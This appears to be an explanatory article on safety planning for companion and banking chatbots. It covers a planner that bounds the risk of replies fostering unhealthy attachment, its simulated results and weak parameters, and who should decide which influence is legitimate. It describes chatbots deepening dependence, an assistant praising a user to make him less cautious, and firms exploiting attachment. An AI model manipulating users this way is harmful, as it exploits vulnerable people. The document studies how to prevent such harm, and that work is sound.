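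In the first plan, the risk after the second turn is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. The third turn adds 0.23 × 0.05 = 0.0115, for a total of 0.0265. In the second plan, the second reinforcing reply alone brings a risk of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the last turn adds 0.42 × 0.05 = 0.021, for a total of 0.111. With δ at 0.05, only the first plan passes.

A filter that looks one turn ahead would calculate a risk of zero at the start of either plan, because no user can move from the low stage to the harmful one in a single turn. If the filter kept a record of earlier turns, its estimate on the second turn would account for the possibility that the user may have moved up, and a 5% threshold would then block the second reinforcing reply, which has a 9% risk. A simple filter can therefore work well as long as later replies can still correct the course of the conversation.

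Planning matters more when protective replies are weaker. If they move users up or down with probability 0.1 each, one reinforcing reply followed by two protective ones carries a risk of 6.1%. The planner would reject even the first reinforcing reply, while the one-turn filter would still calculate no risk and allow it.

New cues can also change the result. With the original probabilities, suppose the user writes, "You understand me better than my friends do," after the first reinforcing reply. If 60% of messages from the middle stage and 10% from the low stage contain such a cue, the probability of the middle stage rises from 0.3 to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.07) = 0.72. Even three protective replies then carry a risk of 7.7%, so no plan passes and the system can only fall back on its most protective strategy.

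The candidate models allow for users who are more susceptible than expected. If every upward probability in the example were 25% higher and every downward one 25% lower, the first plan's risk would be 4.3%, so the plan would still pass. If the error were 50% instead, the true risk would be 6.3%, and a check that covered only the 25% error would approve a plan that exceeds the limit for this user.

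### Choosing among admissible replies

Several replies may pass the check. Picano and Niyato weight each admissible plan by its probability of staying safe, multiplied by a factor that grows with its usefulness. They add up the weights of the plans that begin with the same reply, and the system sends the reply with the largest total.

The paper gives its most reinforcing strategy a score of 1 and its most protective strategy a score of 0.25. With these scores, the admissible plans in the three-stage example that begin with a protective reply have a total weight of 10.8, while the only one that begins with a reinforcing reply has a weight of 4.4. The planner would therefore start with a protective reply, because more admissible plans begin that way, although it could have started with a reinforcing one.

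With five strategies and plans of seven turns, there are 78,125 possible plans. The system avoids calculating every plan's weight during a conversation by using a generative flow network, a neural network trained to build plans with probabilities proportional to their weights. The network's choices agreed with the exact calculation in over 90% of the cases tested. The safety check runs separately, so an error by the network can make a reply less useful but cannot make an inadmissible reply admissible.

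### Results in simulated conversations

Picano and Niyato simulated 600 conversations of 30 turns, with users of low, medium and high susceptibility. They also ran a version in which the most protective strategy was less effective. The table shows the share of conversations that reached the harmful stage when δ was 0.05 and plans were two turns long.

| Method | Main setting | Weaker protective replies |
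|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2.67% | 2.67% |
| One-turn filter with memory | 3.33% | 17.83% |
| Most useful admissible reply at each turn | 6.33% | 7.83% |

In the main setting, the planner produced 16 harmful conversations and the filter produced 20, a difference that is not statistically significant. A filter that used only the latest message also had a harmful-conversation rate of 2.67%, with almost the same average usefulness. In the weaker setting, the planner produced 16 harmful conversations and the filter produced 107, a significant difference, while the two methods were about equally useful. As in the three-stage example, looking ahead helped most when later replies could do little to repair earlier ones.

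The method in the last row applied the same safety check with the same 5% limit, yet harmed more than 5% of users in both settings. One reason is that the check covers only the next 8 turns of a 30-turn conversation. It also assumes that the system will give the protective replies it has planned, but the system makes a new plan at the next turn and may postpone them again. Each reply is acceptable because a safe continuation exists, even if the system never takes it. The planner's lower rate of harm came from how it chose among admissible replies as well as from the check.

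The planner also had no admissible reply in 5.1% of its turns, about one and a half per conversation. On those turns even the best available plan exceeded the limit, so the bound gave no protection.

A method that always chose the safest plan harmed nobody in the simulation but was much less useful than the planner. In the main setting, its average usefulness was about 0.25, the score for redirecting the user to other people, compared with 0.67 for the planner.

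### How far to trust the user model

The safety bound applies only to three candidate models. Picano and Niyato created them by randomly varying the parameters within 25% of their expected values, so the three may miss the most susceptible kind of user even within that range. The method for completing plans also assumes that the same strategy is the most protective at every stage and for every candidate model. This may not hold for real people. Ben might feel rejected if the chatbot kept sending him back to his friends, and Mehta and colleagues cite clinical work that found contradicting a delusion is often ineffective.

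The parameters have weak support. Picano and Niyato found no published figure for the probability that a neutral reply moves the user up a stage, so they assumed 0.06, adjusted for susceptibility. They also made escalation 7.4 times as likely after a reinforcing reply, a ratio they attribute to Moore and colleagues. In the March 2026 version of that study, however, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest soon after the user had done so. The planner needs the chatbot's effect on the user, but this figure concerns the reverse.

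The paper sets the probability of moving back down after a neutral reply at one in eight. It bases this on an estimate, which it attributes to Mehta and colleagues, that influence persists for about eight turns. But that estimate is of how long delusional messages persist, which is different from the chance that an emotional attachment weakens.

Together, the first two figures imply that a reinforcing reply has about a 44% chance per turn of moving an average user up a stage. This is why a policy that always reinforced companionship brought 99.8% of simulated users to the point of displacing human relationships within 30 turns. No evidence suggests that real people are nearly this easily influenced. The simulation can be used to compare methods under its own assumptions, but its percentages aren't estimates of harm to real users.

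The system's most probable stage was also wrong in 44% of turns, though it would have been wrong in 66% using the latest message alone. The team used 1,500 LLM-written messages to estimate how often each cue appears. They also checked the extraction of cues on 177 real messages from WildChat, but other LLMs supplied the reference labels.

No real users took part, and Picano and Niyato accept that the model needs testing against records of relationships that develop over time. Such records would help researchers estimate how often people move between stages, but would not show whether a reply caused the move. To test that, researchers would have to vary replies at random, which Mehta and colleagues consider unethical if it could bring on delusions. Comparing two kinds of protective reply would be more acceptable, since neither is meant to cause harm.

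### Who decides which influence is legitimate

Better data would make the predictions more accurate, but it would not show which changes in a person are acceptable. A good teacher changes what students believe, what they can do and sometimes what they want from life.

Each method depends on somebody's answer to this question. Designers answer it by choosing a baseline when they use a preference penalty, and by deciding which parts of the user are delicate when they use a path-specific objective. Farquhar and colleagues argue that it may be unethical to write down a ranking of people's political views, and their method does not need one. But they acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is ethically complicated.

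That decision can defeat a system's purpose. If the developer of a mathematics tutor marked students' understanding as delicate, the tutor would get no reward for improving it. At the bank, it seems reasonable to reward the assistant for improving Ben's understanding of interest but not for relaxing his attitude to debt. But these effects are hard to separate, because understanding interest may rightly change his attitude to debt.

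Picano and Niyato's system relies on value judgements about the order of the stages, the point at which harm begins and the usefulness scores. Reinforcing companionship has the highest usefulness score and redirecting the user to other people has the lowest, a ranking some users would disagree with. The system also treats the same stage as harmful for every user, although the same degree of attachment could comfort a housebound widow and be a warning sign in a teenager who has stopped seeing friends.

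Letting users decide would respect such differences. Ben could tell the assistant that he wants to become more confident with money but does not want it to encourage him to borrow. Ideally, he would give these instructions before the assistant has influenced him much, but he must be able to revise them later.

One partial test is whether an influence still works when the assistant discloses it. The assistant could tell Ben, "I'm showing you the total cost so that you can compare these loans," and the explanation would work just as well. If it told him that it was praising his judgement to make him less cautious, the praise would have less effect. This test assesses the method of influence and leaves the conclusion to Ben. It is less useful for attachment, because people can know exactly how a companion chatbot works and still grow dependent on it.

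Developers are poorly placed to decide alone what influence on users is acceptable, because they may profit from it. A company could use a model that predicts which replies deepen attachment either to prevent dependence or to lengthen conversations. Mehta and colleagues warn that others could use methods like theirs to profile vulnerable users and exploit moments of weakness.

Picano and Niyato took their five stages from *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, in which Maeda and Buening (2026) criticise treating such harms as malfunctions to be fixed by technical optimisation. Maeda and Buening contrast this with an approach that treats the harms as structural and relies on outside regulators. The two approaches can work together if a regulator, rather than the company, decides which stage counts as harmful, sets the tolerance δ, and checks the user model against what happens to real customers.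 The company would still choose its replies, but it could not make them acceptable by redefining harm.
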